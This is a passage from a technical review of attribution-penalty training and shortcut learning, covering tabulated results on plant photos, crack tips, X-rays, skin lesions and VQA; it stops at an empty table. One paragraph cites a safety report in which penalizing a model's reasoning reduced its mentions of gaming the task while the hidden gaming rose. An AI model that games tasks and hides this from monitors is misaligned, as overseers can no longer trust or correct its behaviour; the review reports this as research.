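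Begley and colleagues proposed a Shapley value that divides the gap in decisions between men and women among the features. These values add up to the whole gap, so lowering the value for sex raises the total for the other features unless the gap shrinks. A zero for sex therefore can't hide an unchanged gap, although the values alone don't identify a fair model.

### A penalty on networks that predict angles

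An experiment from November 2026 shows that accuracy can mislead without a measure of compliance. In *Attribution Through the Decoder*, Bin Zaqy and Bent (2026) trained networks to estimate the time of day from photographs of plants. Each network outputs two numbers, which can be pictured as the coordinates of the tip of a clock hand. A fixed formula converts the hand's direction into a time and ignores its length. The penalty targeted the share of the output's sensitivity that affects only this length. The table gives averages over three runs of ResNet18.

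| Training | Sensitivity that affects only length | Validation error in hours |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.200 | 1.08 |
| Penalty with λ = 0.1 | 0.167 | 1.09 |
| Penalty with λ = 1 | 0.143 | 1.78 |
| Length fixed by the architecture | 0 | 1.07 |

The weaker penalty hardly changed the error, and a comparison with ten new runs per method found no difference either. But the penalty removed only a sixth of the unwanted sensitivity. Fixing the length in the architecture removed all of it, with about the same error.

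The stronger penalty reduced sensitivity only slightly further but greatly increased the error. Some of this increase may come from how Bin Zaqy and Bent selected the networks. They originally used an error measure that depended on the length of the output, which led them to select the network from the first epoch in all three runs.

Bin Zaqy and Bent report that a ViT-B/16 trained with the stronger penalty remained accurate but had no usable attribution structure. Deleting more pixels in order of their attribution did not change the prediction any further, so the attribution map was not a useful ranking of the pixels. Bin Zaqy and Bent describe the result as suggestive and under-powered because they trained only one network for each setting. The prediction could also stay unchanged if the network had mostly stopped using the photograph. The result is a reason to check attributions after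 training, but it is weak evidence that strong penalties generally destroy them.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a parallel case involving a model's written reasoning rather than feature attributions. In a small training run that accidentally penalized that reasoning, terms related to gaming the task fell by 61%, while the share of such gaming that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

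### Targets based on physical causes

Attribution penalties may still change a network's behavior despite these failures. If an attribution has high fidelity, training can't change it much without changing which features the network uses. If the target attribution also marks the real cause of the outcome, that change should improve accuracy on new data.

In *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations*, Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2025) tested this idea on cracks in metal. Their networks receive measurements of how a metal surface shifts under load and mark the pixels at the crack tip. Earlier networks of the same type had mainly used the path behind the tip, where the measurements often contain artifacts. Fracture theory predicts high stress around the tip, so Talies and colleagues used the calculated stress field as the target.

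They first compared seven attribution methods and chose one that did well on fidelity, which combines gradients with the activity of the network's inner layers. They trained the networks for 30 ordinary epochs, then for 370 with a penalty weight of 2. One target marked every high-stress pixel equally, and another faded gradually with the stress. For comparison, they used targets in one or two corners of the image, which they expected to be less informative. The table shows averages over ten networks for each target.

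| Target | Validation loss (lower is better) | Share of valid outputs on a different specimen | Deletion score before and after the penalty (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stress region | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.51 → 0.36 |
| Gradual stress field | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.47 → 0.31 |
| One corner | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.47 → 0.59 |
| Two corners | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.52 → 0.55 |
| No penalty | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.60 |

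An output is valid if the network marks exactly one connected region. The other specimen had a different geometry and load, and supplied 102 measurements. A lower deletion score means higher fidelity, because removing the most important parts of the input destroys the prediction more quickly.

Networks trained with the high-stress region as the target gave valid outputs for about eight more of the 102 measurements than ordinary networks did. Their validation loss and fidelity also improved. The gain in validity is evidence that the networks' behavior changed, because the validity test uses only their outputs, not their attributions.

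The corner targets had a different effect. They moved the attribution maps towards the corners without increasing the validation loss, but they lowered fidelity, meaning that the maps described the networks less accurately, as the skeptical view predicts. Talies and colleagues used the same form of penalty and the same λ throughout, so the difference came from the target.

However, a target based on physics was not enough by itself. The gradual stress field gave the same low validation loss as the high-stress region, but only 67% of its outputs on the different specimen were valid, with large variation between runs. Even a valid output can mark the wrong place, and this specimen had no labels to check against. Talies and colleagues also selected each network at its lowest validation loss and reported that loss, so the losses show the best each method achieved. Because they did this for every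 method, the comparison is fairer than the individual figures.

Dembinsky and colleagues accept that attribution penalties can be useful when the target has a causal basis, and they cite the crack experiment as an example. They object to assuming that any region a person finds plausible has one.

### How to tell a changed model from a changed explanation

The most direct test of whether a network relies on a suspected feature is to change the feature and count how many predictions change. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) turned this test into a score. They start with images that don't contain the shortcut and that the network doesn't assign to the class associated with the shortcut. They then add the shortcut and record the share of images that switch to that class. If 180 out of 200 switch, the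 score is 0.9. They treat a network as reliant on the shortcut if its score is above 0.85, and as normal if its score is below 0.1 for every shortcut they test.

Running this test on networks trained with and without an attribution penalty shows whether the penalty changed the model or mostly its explanation. If the attribution on a hospital tag falls sharply but adding the tag still changes 90% of the predictions, the penalty has mostly changed the explanation. If adding the tag now changes only 10% of them, the network has largely stopped using it. The test works only when someone knows what the shortcut is and can add it realistically.

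Attribution maps can't replace this test. Adebayo and colleagues added a tag to X-rays and dog photographs and gave the images to normal networks, which did not rely on the tag. The attribution maps still resembled the map expected from a network that used only the tag. Their average similarity was between 0.41 and 0.81, on a scale where 1 means identical and two random images score far below 0.1. The maps also failed to show when networks relied on a blurred background. A penalty can therefore remove attribution from a feature the network never used, or miss a feature it does use.

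When nobody can add or remove the feature, it helps to compare the predictions of the penalized and ordinary networks one by one, because equally accurate networks can make different predictions. In a two-class problem, two networks with 90% accuracy can disagree on up to 20% of examples. Two ordinary networks trained from different starting points also disagree on some examples, so their disagreement should serve as the baseline. Begley and colleagues continued training an existing network, which makes high agreement more likely than if they had trained a new one from scratch.

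If the constraint has a practical purpose, such as equal treatment of men and women, the evaluation should measure that outcome directly. In the census example, there was a gap between men and women even though the Shapley value was zero.

Checking the network with an attribution method not used in training adds some evidence of whether the network itself has changed, especially if the method changes inputs and records the outputs. In the example with f(x) = 3x² − 2x³, the unchanged SHAP value shows that the network still uses the shortcut. Fidelity tests help to interpret such checks, because a difference between two networks' maps is only weak evidence about the networks if either map has low fidelity. If both maps have high fidelity but highlight different features, the networks probably use different features.

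Among results with a small loss of accuracy, this objection is stronger against those where both the penalty and the measure of compliance use gradients at the training examples. It is weaker against results that use Jiao and colleagues' stability measure or Di Cecco's measure of interactions, because both reflect how the network's output responds to its inputs.

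## Whether the test data resemble the training data

A penalty that changes which features a network uses can lower accuracy on one test set and raise it on another. A network that stops using a shortcut loses accuracy on test data where the shortcut still predicts the label, as it did in the training data, but gains accuracy where the shortcut has become uninformative or misleading.

### A feature whose effect changes

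The earlier linear example can show both outcomes for a single model. With uncorrelated features, the penalty reduces the learned weight on x₂ from 1 to w₂ = 1/(1 + λ). Suppose that the true weight of x₂ is 1 in the training data but c in the test data. The error in excess of the noise is then

excess error = (c − w₂)².

| λ | w₂ | Excess error if c = 1 (no shift) | Excess error if c = 0 (feature irrelevant) | Excess error if c = −1 (effect reversed) |
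|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.01 | 1.19 |
| very large | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each row describes one trained model, and only the test data differ between the last three columns. Raising λ from 0 to 1 adds 0.25 to the error on unshifted data. On test data where the feature's effect is reversed, the same increase lowers the error from 4 to 2.25.

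The penalty can help even if the feature's effect weakens without reversing. It lowers the error whenever (c − w₂)² is less than (c − 1)², which happens when c is below (1 + w₂)/2. With λ = 1 this threshold is 0.75, so the penalty helps if the feature has lost more than a quarter of its effect. Removing the feature helps only if it has lost more than half.

The test data may also be mixed, with the effect reversed for a share q of the cases and unchanged for the rest. The average excess error is then 4q without the penalty and 0.25 + 2q with λ = 1, so the penalty lowers it when q exceeds one eighth.

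The choice of λ depends on the data in the same way. Someone who tunes λ on unshifted data will choose 0, because every increase raises the error. On data where the effect has reversed, every increase lowers the error, so the best λ is the largest one available.

### Artificial shortcuts

Experiments with artificial shortcuts also show a benefit when the test data differ from the training data. On the handwritten digits with gray squares, an ordinary network was only 55% accurate when the squares in the test images had random shades. The same architecture reached 96% when Ross and colleagues trained and tested it on digits without squares. Penalizing the network's gradients with respect to the squares raised accuracy on the random-shade images to the same level, a gain of about 41 percentage points.

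Ignoring the squares probably lowers accuracy by a few points on new images where the shade still reveals the digit, since training accuracy was 99.6% with the squares and 98% without them. Ross and colleagues don't report a test on such images. Dembinsky and colleagues tested on images with random shortcuts and on images with the original ones, and found that gains on the first often came with unchanged or lower accuracy on the second.

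On the dataset that combined flower and tumor measurements, the ordinary network lost 11 percentage points of accuracy when the test data lacked the flower measurements. Networks trained with a penalty on those measurements had almost the same accuracy with and without them. These results are averages over 350 random splits, but every split uses the same 100 examples. Each test set has about 33 examples, so the 11-point drop is three or four more errors per split.

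*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compared six methods on the digits with squares and on a version with small pictures of clothing. The table shows accuracy on test images with random shades, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Digits | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on data without squares | 98.8% | 89.1% |
| Ordinary | 78.9% | 58.3% |
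| Gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues | 98.8% | 89.4% |
| The same penalty on Grad-CAM, a coarser attribution from inner layers | 97.4% | 78.6% |
| Penalty based on influence functions, which use second derivatives | 99.1% | 87.6% |
| Penalty on contextual decomposition | 97.1% | 76.7% |
| Reward for attribution on the object | 96.6% | 58.2% |
| Extra training images with the square randomized | 98.9% | 87.7% |

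The gradient penalty recovered all the lost accuracy on both datasets. Rewarding attribution on the object did not improve accuracy on the clothing dataset, and Friedrich and colleagues suspect that such a reward is too weak to overcome a shortcut elsewhere. These conditions favor a penalty, because the shortcut occupies a small, known area and is useless in the test data.

### Chest X-rays with and without a shift

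Viviano and colleagues made a more realistic comparison by testing the same methods on X-rays with and without a shift. One task was to detect an enlarged heart in images from two collections, PadChest and NIH. In the shifted version, 90% of the sick patients in the training data came from PadChest and 10% from NIH, while the validation and test data had the opposite split. Each dataset had equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, and equal numbers of images from each collection, so the collection was a strong clue to the diagnosis. The mask was a circle that left out the edges of the image, where the collections differ visibly.

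The other task was to detect pneumonia, and the masks were boxes around the signs of disease. The shortcut was the direction in which the X-rays passed through the patient, front to back or back to front. Again, 90% of the sick patients in training were X-rayed in one direction, and the pattern was reversed in the test data. Both tasks also had a version in which the shortcut was unrelated to the disease.

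Two of the methods penalize input gradients outside the mask. One is the penalty of Ross and colleagues, and the other is GradMask, which uses the gradient of the difference between the two class scores. The other methods use the mask differently:

- *Shuffled-background training* randomly rearranges the pixels outside the mask in every training image.
- *ActDiff* penalizes the difference between the network's internal activity for an image and for its shuffled version.
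- *Adversarial training* uses another network that tries to tell these two kinds of activity apart, and trains the main network to make this impossible.

The table shows the AUC on the test data, averaged over ten runs. The mortality experiment used the same ranking measure. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the network tends to rank patients the wrong way round.

| Training | Heart, no shift | Heart, shift | Pneumonia, no shift | Pneumonia, shift |
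|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| Ross penalty | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| GradMask | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| Shuffled background | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| ActDiff | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Adversarial | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.62 |

When there was no shift between the training and test data, both gradient penalties performed within 0.01 of ordinary training. The large drops in performance came from other methods, such as ActDiff on the heart data and shuffled backgrounds on the pneumonia data. For gradient penalties, Viviano and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that training with masks hurts performance when there is no shift.

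The small losses in accuracy are weak evidence that complying with the constraint does little harm, however, because the attributions mostly stayed where they were. Viviano and colleagues measured the overlap between the mask and the pixels with the highest attribution, divided by their combined area. For input gradients, GradMask on hearts raised this ratio from 0.48 to 0.55, but in the other three cases it fell by 0.01 or 0.02.

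With the shift, GradMask raised the AUC from 0.70 to 0.74 on hearts, about twice the difference that chance would typically produce between two sets of ten runs. On pneumonia it raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.49, no better than guessing. If the healthy patients had the opposite split, a network that used only the view would score 0.90 on data like the training data and 0.10 on the reversed data. The ordinary network's 0.20 therefore suggests that it relied mainly on the view. GradMask may have stopped the network from using the view without helping it recognize pneumonia, or the effects of the view and the signs of pneumonia may have canceled out.

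### Why the gradient penalties differed

The penalty of Ross and colleagues didn't help under either shift, but both times the search had set its weight λ to 0.0001, the lowest value allowed, which left the penalty almost inactive. On the pneumonia task, the penalized and ordinary networks also had the same learning rate, and their results were nearly identical. On the heart task, the penalized network's learning rate was about one-twelfth of the ordinary network's, which may explain why its AUC was 0.13 lower.

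Viviano and colleagues ran a further experiment with λ fixed at 1. The AUC on shifted pneumonia data was 0.36 with the penalty and 0.37 without it, which suggests that a stronger penalty would not have helped much either.

GradMask may have done better partly because the Ross penalty has little effect on uncertain predictions. The Ross penalty multiplies the gradient of the log-odds by 1 − 2p, where p is the probability of one class, and this factor is close to zero when p is near 0.5. GradMask penalizes the gradient without this factor. Viviano and colleagues did not test this explanation.

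The learning rate also matters for ActDiff's results. In a wider search for the shifted pneumonia task, Viviano and colleagues found a network with an AUC of 0.71 and a λ of about 10⁻¹². A penalty that small can hardly have influenced training, so something else must have raised the AUC from 0.20. The most obvious candidate is the learning rate, which was almost 600 times lower than for ordinary training. In the unshifted pneumonia task, ActDiff's AUC was only 0.61 even though λ was about 10⁻¹⁵. Neither the gain nor the loss on pneumonia is therefore good evidence about the effect of the mask. GradMask's gains are more credible because its learning rates were close to those of the ordinary networks.

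### Better-placed attribution without better generalization

Viviano and colleagues expected networks with better-placed attributions to generalize better. This was true in a set of artificial images where the network had to tell whether an image contained one cross or two. A box in one of the bottom corners indicated the correct class during training and the wrong class in the test. The ordinary network's test AUC fell to 0, and networks that placed more attribution on the crosses did better. The two gradient penalties stopped the network from relying on the box, but training with them was unstable and never reached the best performance.

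In the shifted X-rays, the relationship disappeared. ActDiff raised the AUC on pneumonia from 0.20 to 0.68, while the overlap between its integrated gradients and the boxes fell from 0.05 to 0.02. On hearts, shuffled backgrounds gave the highest AUC of all but slightly lowered the overlap for input gradients, from 0.40 to 0.38, so the attribution maps did not show what caused either gain.

A likely explanation is that the shortcuts affect different parts of the image. The box in the artificial images occupies a few pixels outside the mask. A different X-ray machine or view changes the whole image, including the part inside the mask, so a network can put all its attribution on the lungs and still recognize where the image came from. Viviano and colleagues point out that none of their methods is guaranteed to remove a shortcut inside the mask.

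A penalty can target such a shortcut without a mask. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested a method called RR-ClArC, which first finds a direction v in the network's internal activity a that separates images with the shortcut from images without it. Its penalty is

penalty = (∇ₐ(m · f) · v)²,

where f contains the class scores and m sets how much each class counts. This discourages the output from changing along v, wherever the shortcut appears in the image. The method depends on an accurate v and on labels that indicate which images contain the shortcut. In Delzer and Bender's comparison, methods that use explanations generally did better than those that don't, but the most consistent one adds edited training images instead of penalizing attributions.

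### Tuning when the validation data share the shortcut

Viviano and colleagues tuned their main experiments on validation data in which the shortcut was reversed. Developers often have no such data. Delzer and Bender note that validation and test sets commonly contain the same shortcut as the training set, so a network performs better in testing than it will in use.

Viviano and colleagues trained five networks per method, with the same 90% split in the training and validation data, and set λ to 1 for each method that used it. The split was still reversed in the test data.

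| Training | Heart, validation AUC | Heart, test AUC | Pneumonia, validation AUC | Pneumonia, test AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| Ross penalty | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.36 |
| GradMask | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| Shuffled background | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.43 |

Validation scores showed almost no sign of the failures. Training with shuffled backgrounds had the highest test AUC on both tasks but the lowest validation AUC among these four methods, so a developer relying on validation would have rejected it. Without shifted validation data, GradMask kept its gain on hearts but lost its gain on pneumonia. The ordinary network's AUC on shifted pneumonia data differs from the 0.20 in the main experiment, so only comparisons within the same experiment are reliable.

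Viviano and colleagues recommend validation data from a different environment, but anyone who has such data with labels could also train on it. In the heart task, adding the 2,770 validation images to the 5,542 training images would have reduced the share of sick patients who came from PadChest from 90% to about 63%. A penalty that needs shifted data for tuning should therefore be compared with ordinary training on all the available data, a comparison Viviano and colleagues don't report.

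Delzer and Bender studied the common intermediate case, where the validation data contain a few examples on which the shortcut fails. They found that having so few of these examples makes tuning unreliable. For instance, if a network's true accuracy on a group is 50% and the validation data include only 20 images from it, the measured accuracy will typically be off by about 11 percentage points, which is more than many of the differences in accuracy between penalty weights.

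### Natural shortcuts in skin images

ISIC, a widely used archive of skin lesion photographs, contains an accidental shortcut. Some of its harmless moles have large colored patches beside them, left over from a study of children's moles, so a network can learn to treat the patches as a sign that a lesion is harmless.

*Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) measured how this shortcut affects accuracy by training four pretrained architectures to distinguish moles from melanomas, once with patches in half of the mole images and once without patches. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four architectures.

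| Training images | Test images without patches | Test images with patches |
|---|---|---|
| Without patches | 87.0% | 87.2% |
| With patches | 83.8% | 90.0% |

Learning the shortcut raised accuracy by about 3 points on test data with the patches and lowered it by about 3 points on data without them. All four architectures showed both effects. The study did not test an attribution penalty, but the networks trained without patches give a rough idea of what a perfectly effective penalty could achieve.

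The errors can also be dangerous. When the study pasted patches into ten images of melanomas, the average prediction switched to harmless for three of the four architectures trained with patches. Neither test set in the table contains such images, so the results on both understate the worst effect of the shortcut.

Penalties have had mixed results on these photographs. Friedrich and colleagues removed all images with patches from their test set, which should have favored networks that ignore patches. Ordinary training reached 88.4%, and none of the six methods did better. Five came within one point of that, and the penalty based on influence functions fell to 80.3%. The Ross penalty did change the attributions, reducing the share of the patch area highlighted by input gradients from 33% to 17%.

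One possible reason is that the networks had found another shortcut. After penalizing the patches, Friedrich and colleagues noticed attribution on the dark corners of some photographs. Another possible reason is that overall accuracy can hide a gain for one group of patients and a loss for another.

In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) therefore measured accuracy separately for cancerous lesions, harmless lesions with patches and harmless lesions without them. They compared earlier penalties with new ones. The new penalties also limit the masked gradients at nearby inputs, because a gradient can be zero at a training example while the network still uses the feature. The table shows the average accuracy over the three groups and the accuracy for the worst group.

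| Training | Average over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.0% | 51.7% |
| Ross penalty | 72.5% | 63.0% |
| Ross penalty on gradients averaged over noisy copies | 86.2% | 64.6% |
| Penalty using randomly chosen nearby inputs | 87.3% | 78.2% |
| Penalty using a guaranteed bound for nearby inputs | 85.4% | 71.5% |

The Ross penalty raised accuracy for the worst group by 11 points but lowered average accuracy by almost 10. If the same group was worst in every run, average accuracy for the other two groups fell from about 97% to 77%. Ghitu and colleagues suggest that this penalty made the network less sensitive to the lesion as well as the patches. The penalties that also covered nearby inputs improved both accuracies, so this trade-off isn't inevitable on natural data. However, accuracy for the worst group had standard deviations of up to 10 points between runs among the methods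 in the table.

The Ross penalty again gave mixed results on two other natural datasets. Average accuracy on microscope images of plant leaves rose from 70.8% to 74.5%, a difference well within the variation between runs. On a small set of ImageNet photographs with marked backgrounds, accuracy fell from 99.1% to 95.5%. One of the new penalties kept accuracy on these photographs at 99.1% and made the network rely more on the main object.

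### Which test set answers which question

*Feature salience* (2026) argues that using a shortcut is a problem only if the shortcut's relationship with the label changes between training and use. Attributions for a single trained network can't show whether it will change, so researchers have to choose test data based on what they know about where people will use the network.

| Practical question | Suitable test data |
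|---|---|
| How accurate will the network be on new cases from the same source? | Randomly held-out cases, with the shortcut left as it is |
| Does the network still depend on a known shortcut? | Cases with the shortcut assigned at random, or the same cases with and without it |
| How accurate will it be at another hospital? | Labeled cases from that hospital |
| Which patients could the shortcut harm? | Separate results for each group, including cases where the shortcut points to the wrong answer |

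A test with a reversed shortcut shows how badly a network could fail, but it poorly predicts the network's error in use unless a reversal is likely. In the linear example, the unpenalized model has an excess error of 4 if the feature's effect reverses and only 1 if the feature becomes irrelevant. A reversed test can therefore make a penalty look much more valuable than it will be in practice.

A hospital that expects a mixture of cases needs both unshifted and shifted results. In the skin-image study, avoiding the shortcut raised accuracy by 3.2 points on the test set without patches and lowered it by 2.8 on the set with patches. A penalty with the same effects would raise overall accuracy as long as fewer than about 53% of the hospital's cases resembled the set with patches. The hospital might still want the penalty above that threshold, because a missed melanoma does far more harm than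 a false alarm.

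## Whether the target attributions are correct

The loss of accuracy also depends on the target attributions, which can be flawed in three ways. They can rule out a feature that the network needs. They can be right in principle but imprecise, like a mask that cuts off part of an object. They can also match the features a person would point to, but not those the best available network needs to tell the classes apart.

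### Forbidding a useful feature

Forbidding a useful feature permanently raises the error if no other feature carries the same information. *From Attribution to Action* proves this for the best possible predictor on data like the training data, and also proves that restricting that predictor to some of the relevant features never lowers its expected error. The excess error of 1 − ρ² in the earlier linear example is a special case of this increase.

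The loss of accuracy can be temporary if the model can use another feature to predict the class. In the small artificial images of Ross and colleagues, for example, either the four corner pixels or the three top-middle pixels are enough to determine the class. The table shows how four masks changed accuracy for a given number of training examples.

| Pixels the network may use | Numbers left out of 75 | Effect on accuracy |
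|---|---|---|
| Only the corners | 12 | Much higher: 95% with fewer than 100 examples |
| All except the top-middle pixels | 66 | Higher |
| Only the top-middle pixels | 9 | Higher |
| All except the corners | 63 | Lower, until the training set is large enough |

Two of these masks forbid the corners, which ordinary training relies on, but only one lowered accuracy. That mask allowed every other pixel, so it removed the easier rule without narrowing the search for the harder one. The other mask allowed only the top-middle pixels, which also ruled out the 18 pixels that carry no information. Forbidding a useful feature may therefore do less harm if the target also shows where the remaining information is.

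### Imprecise masks

The effect of mask errors depends on whether they are random or systematic. Take the linear example with uncorrelated features, and suppose that the masks wrongly mark x₂ as irrelevant in a random share m of the training examples. The penalty on x₂ then applies only to those examples, so its average weight is mλ and

excess error = (mλ / (1 + mλ))².

With λ = 1, the excess error is 0.25 if every mask is wrong but only 0.008 if a tenth of them are. With λ = 10, the excess error is 0.25 even if only a tenth are wrong. A moderate penalty can therefore work despite occasional mistakes by annotators, but not when a tool makes the same mistake in every image.

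General-purpose segmentation models, which outline objects without being given the task, can make such systematic mistakes. *From Attribution to Action* tested masks from one of them, the Segment Anything Model (SAM). In one photograph of dogs, the mask mostly covered the surroundings. Blurring everything outside the SAM masks lowered an ordinary network's accuracy from 85.4% to 80.0% on the photograph collection VOC2007 and from 80.8% to 75.1% on another, LabelMe. The masks had evidently left out useful parts of the images.

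The paper's own method, ALIGN, learns the masks instead. It alternates between training the classifier and training a second, smaller network, the masker. The masker learns to keep only regions that are enough for the classifier to recognize the correct class, and further penalties keep the masks small and smooth. The classifier then learns to match its attributions to the masks. The table shows test accuracy in percent on four photograph collections and includes versions of the method that used other targets.

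| Target | VOC2007 | LabelMe | Caltech101 | SUN09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.61 | 80.31 | 99.95 | 81.76 |
| SAM mask | 85.51 | 77.66 | 99.80 | 79.70 |
| Brightness of each pixel | 86.90 | 78.79 | 99.86 | 80.13 |
| Learned mask | 86.91 | 80.23 | 99.98 | 82.54 |

SAM masks lowered accuracy on all four collections, by more than two points on LabelMe and SUN09, although the paper describes the SAM and brightness targets as improvements over no target. Learned masks avoided these losses and raised accuracy by 1.3 points on VOC2007 and 0.8 on SUN09. But pixel brightness did just as well on VOC2007, even though it reveals little about where the object is, so the gain there probably didn't depend on having a good mask.

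Learned masks also have a weakness that human masks don't, because the masker keeps whatever helps the classifier, which can include the background if it predicts the label. When the paper's networks were trained on one collection and tested on the other three, ALIGN was more accurate than ordinary training in 8 of 12 cases, with differences ranging from a gain of 6.6 points to a loss of 7.6.

### Plausible targets that don't separate the classes

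For some tasks, the words or regions a person would mark are relevant but don't help tell the classes apart. The word "alarm" shows that a request is about an alarm, but not whether the user wants to set one or check one. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* found this problem in targets from LIME, a method that hides words and fits a simple linear model to the changes in output. Some classes shared many of their highest-scoring words, and ordinary networks tended to confuse those classes.

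The study's alternative, CAP, gives a large language model the full list of classes, then scores words by hiding them and measuring how the probability of the correct class changes. This should give higher scores to words that separate similar classes. The study used these scores as target attributions for a smaller language model that sorts bank customers' questions into 77 classes. The table shows the smaller model's accuracy.

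| Target | Five training examples per class | All training data | All training data, altered test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 92.6% | 70.3% |
| Integrated gradients of an ordinary network | 79.1% | 93.0% | 77.9% |
| LIME | 78.5% | 92.8% | 75.9% |
| CAP | 78.8% | 93.4% | 78.2% |
| All three combined | 78.6% | 93.5% | 85.0% |

With five examples per class, every target added 4.5 to 5.1 points. The largest gain came from integrated gradients, even though the network that supplied them had the same architecture and training examples as the one being trained. That target contained no outside knowledge about banking, so most of the gain may have come from regularization. The supposed flaw in the LIME scores reduced the gain by at most 0.6 points.

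When networks were trained on all the data, the targets ranked as the study predicted, but the gains were below one point. The differences were much larger on questions that another language model had altered by inserting misleading keywords. But the study chose those keywords with CAP, and this choice favors networks trained on CAP scores. The study reports no test with random word scores, so it can't show how much the content of the targets mattered.

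### Rough knowledge of an average effect

A constraint that restricts the network less can tolerate more errors in its target. Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026), in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*, constrained a network's average response to a feature rather than its attributions for individual examples. For a network h and a feature x₁, the partial dependence is

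PD(x₁) = (1/N) Σᵢ h(x₁, other features of example i).

The partial dependence of concrete strength on age at 28 days is the average predicted strength when the age of every sample is set to 28 days and the other features are left unchanged. Repeating this for other ages gives a curve. The penalty is the mean squared distance between this curve and a target curve, such as a × ln(age) + b. Training also fits a and b, so the user chooses the shape of the effect but not its size.

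A penalty on local attributions restricts the network at each example, while a penalty on partial dependence restricts only an average over examples. Suppose the output is x₁x₂, and x₂ is 1 for half the examples and −1 for the rest. Every prediction depends on x₁, but the opposite effects cancel out, so the partial dependence on x₁ is flat. A flat curve therefore doesn't prove that the network ignores the feature. For the same reason, a network can match a wrong target curve and still get many individual predictions right.

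Claes and colleagues tested two wrong targets. In an artificial problem, two features affected the outcome through a sine curve, and the target was a sum of waves that couldn't reproduce that curve exactly. The constraint still lowered the error with 50, 150 and 300 training examples. This was a mild test because the allowed waves can follow the true curve to within a tenth of its height.

The other test used real data on concrete, whose strength grows roughly with the logarithm of its age. A logarithmic target lowered the error when training data were scarce, but the advantage disappeared with 100 examples. A square-root target did no better than ordinary training. But when the networks were trained only on concrete up to 15 days old and tested on older samples, the square-root target did almost as well as the logarithmic one, and far better than ordinary training. This worked only when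 the penalty was also applied at ages with no training examples.

Within the range of the training data, the examples already show the true shape, so a wrong target curve has little effect. Beyond that range, an ordinary network has no examples to guide it, and almost any curve that rises and then flattens is an improvement. This tolerance of wrong curves can't be the result of the search for λ switching the constraint off, because the lowest value allowed was 0.25. But both targets were roughly right, and a target with strength falling as concrete ages would have been a harder test.

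### Replacing the target with random numbers

The brightness masks and the bank questions suggest that a target's content may not always matter. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested this directly for visual question answering (VQA), in which a network answers questions about images. In their main dataset, VQA-CPv2, the common answers differ between the training and test data, so networks that guess from the question alone do badly. For example, "no" is more common than "yes" in the training data but less common in the test data.

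Two methods, HINT and SCR, had raised accuracy on this dataset by 8 to 10 points. Both use information from people about which image regions matter, and train the network to have larger gradients there. Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with inverted importance scores, which favored the irrelevant regions, and with random scores, either fixed or redrawn every epoch. The table shows average accuracy over five runs, including results on VQAv2, a dataset without the shift in answers.

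| Target | HINT, VQA-CPv2 | SCR, VQA-CPv2 | HINT, VQAv2 | SCR, VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 40.1% | 64.4% | 64.4% |
| Human | 48.2% | 49.1% | 61.3% | 61.3% |
| Inverted | 48.0% | 49.2% | 60.3% | 59.1% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% | 59.5% | 61.4% |
| Random, redrawn | 48.1% | 49.2% | 59.4% | 61.5% |

On VQA-CPv2, all the targets worked equally well. A penalty that pushed the scores of all answers towards zero, without using image regions, reached 48.9%. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the methods work by weakening the network's tendency to give common answers. Accuracy on the training data fell from 84% to between 70% and 76% with HINT and SCR, and accuracy on VQAv2, where this tendency helps, fell too. Some of the drop on VQAv2 may have come from continuing training only on the examples with human information, because accuracy rose slightly when Shrestha and colleagues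 used the whole training set.

The results by question type support their explanation. With human scores, HINT raised accuracy on yes/no questions from 41.1% to 65.2%, but only from 47.2% to 47.5% on questions that were neither yes/no nor about numbers. Human information may have helped SCR on these other questions, where it reached 48.0% with human scores and 45.1% with random ones. This difference doesn't show up in the overall averages because random scores did better on yes/no questions, with 74.7% against 70.3%.

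The networks also matched the human targets poorly. Even with human scores, the region that most influenced a correct answer was among the three most relevant regions only 30% of the time for HINT and 20% for SCR. The experiment therefore shows that these methods didn't need correct targets to produce their gains, but a network that did match a correct target could still gain from it.

The targets may also have been wrong for the networks, even if they were right for people. VQA networks often receive a list of features for detected objects instead of the raw image. If the features for a cup don't describe it correctly, directing the network to them gives it little useful information. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) argues that such mismatches are common, and found that these methods can work much better when the evaluation corrects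 for them.

### A case where the content mattered

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) also used random targets in *VisFIS*, but got the opposite result. Their method has one attribution penalty that aligns input gradients with each object's annotated importance and another that shrinks the gradients of unimportant objects. It also trains the network on altered inputs, to answer correctly when only the important objects are visible and to be uncertain when only the unimportant ones are. The table shows accuracy on test data whose common answers differ from those in training.

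| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
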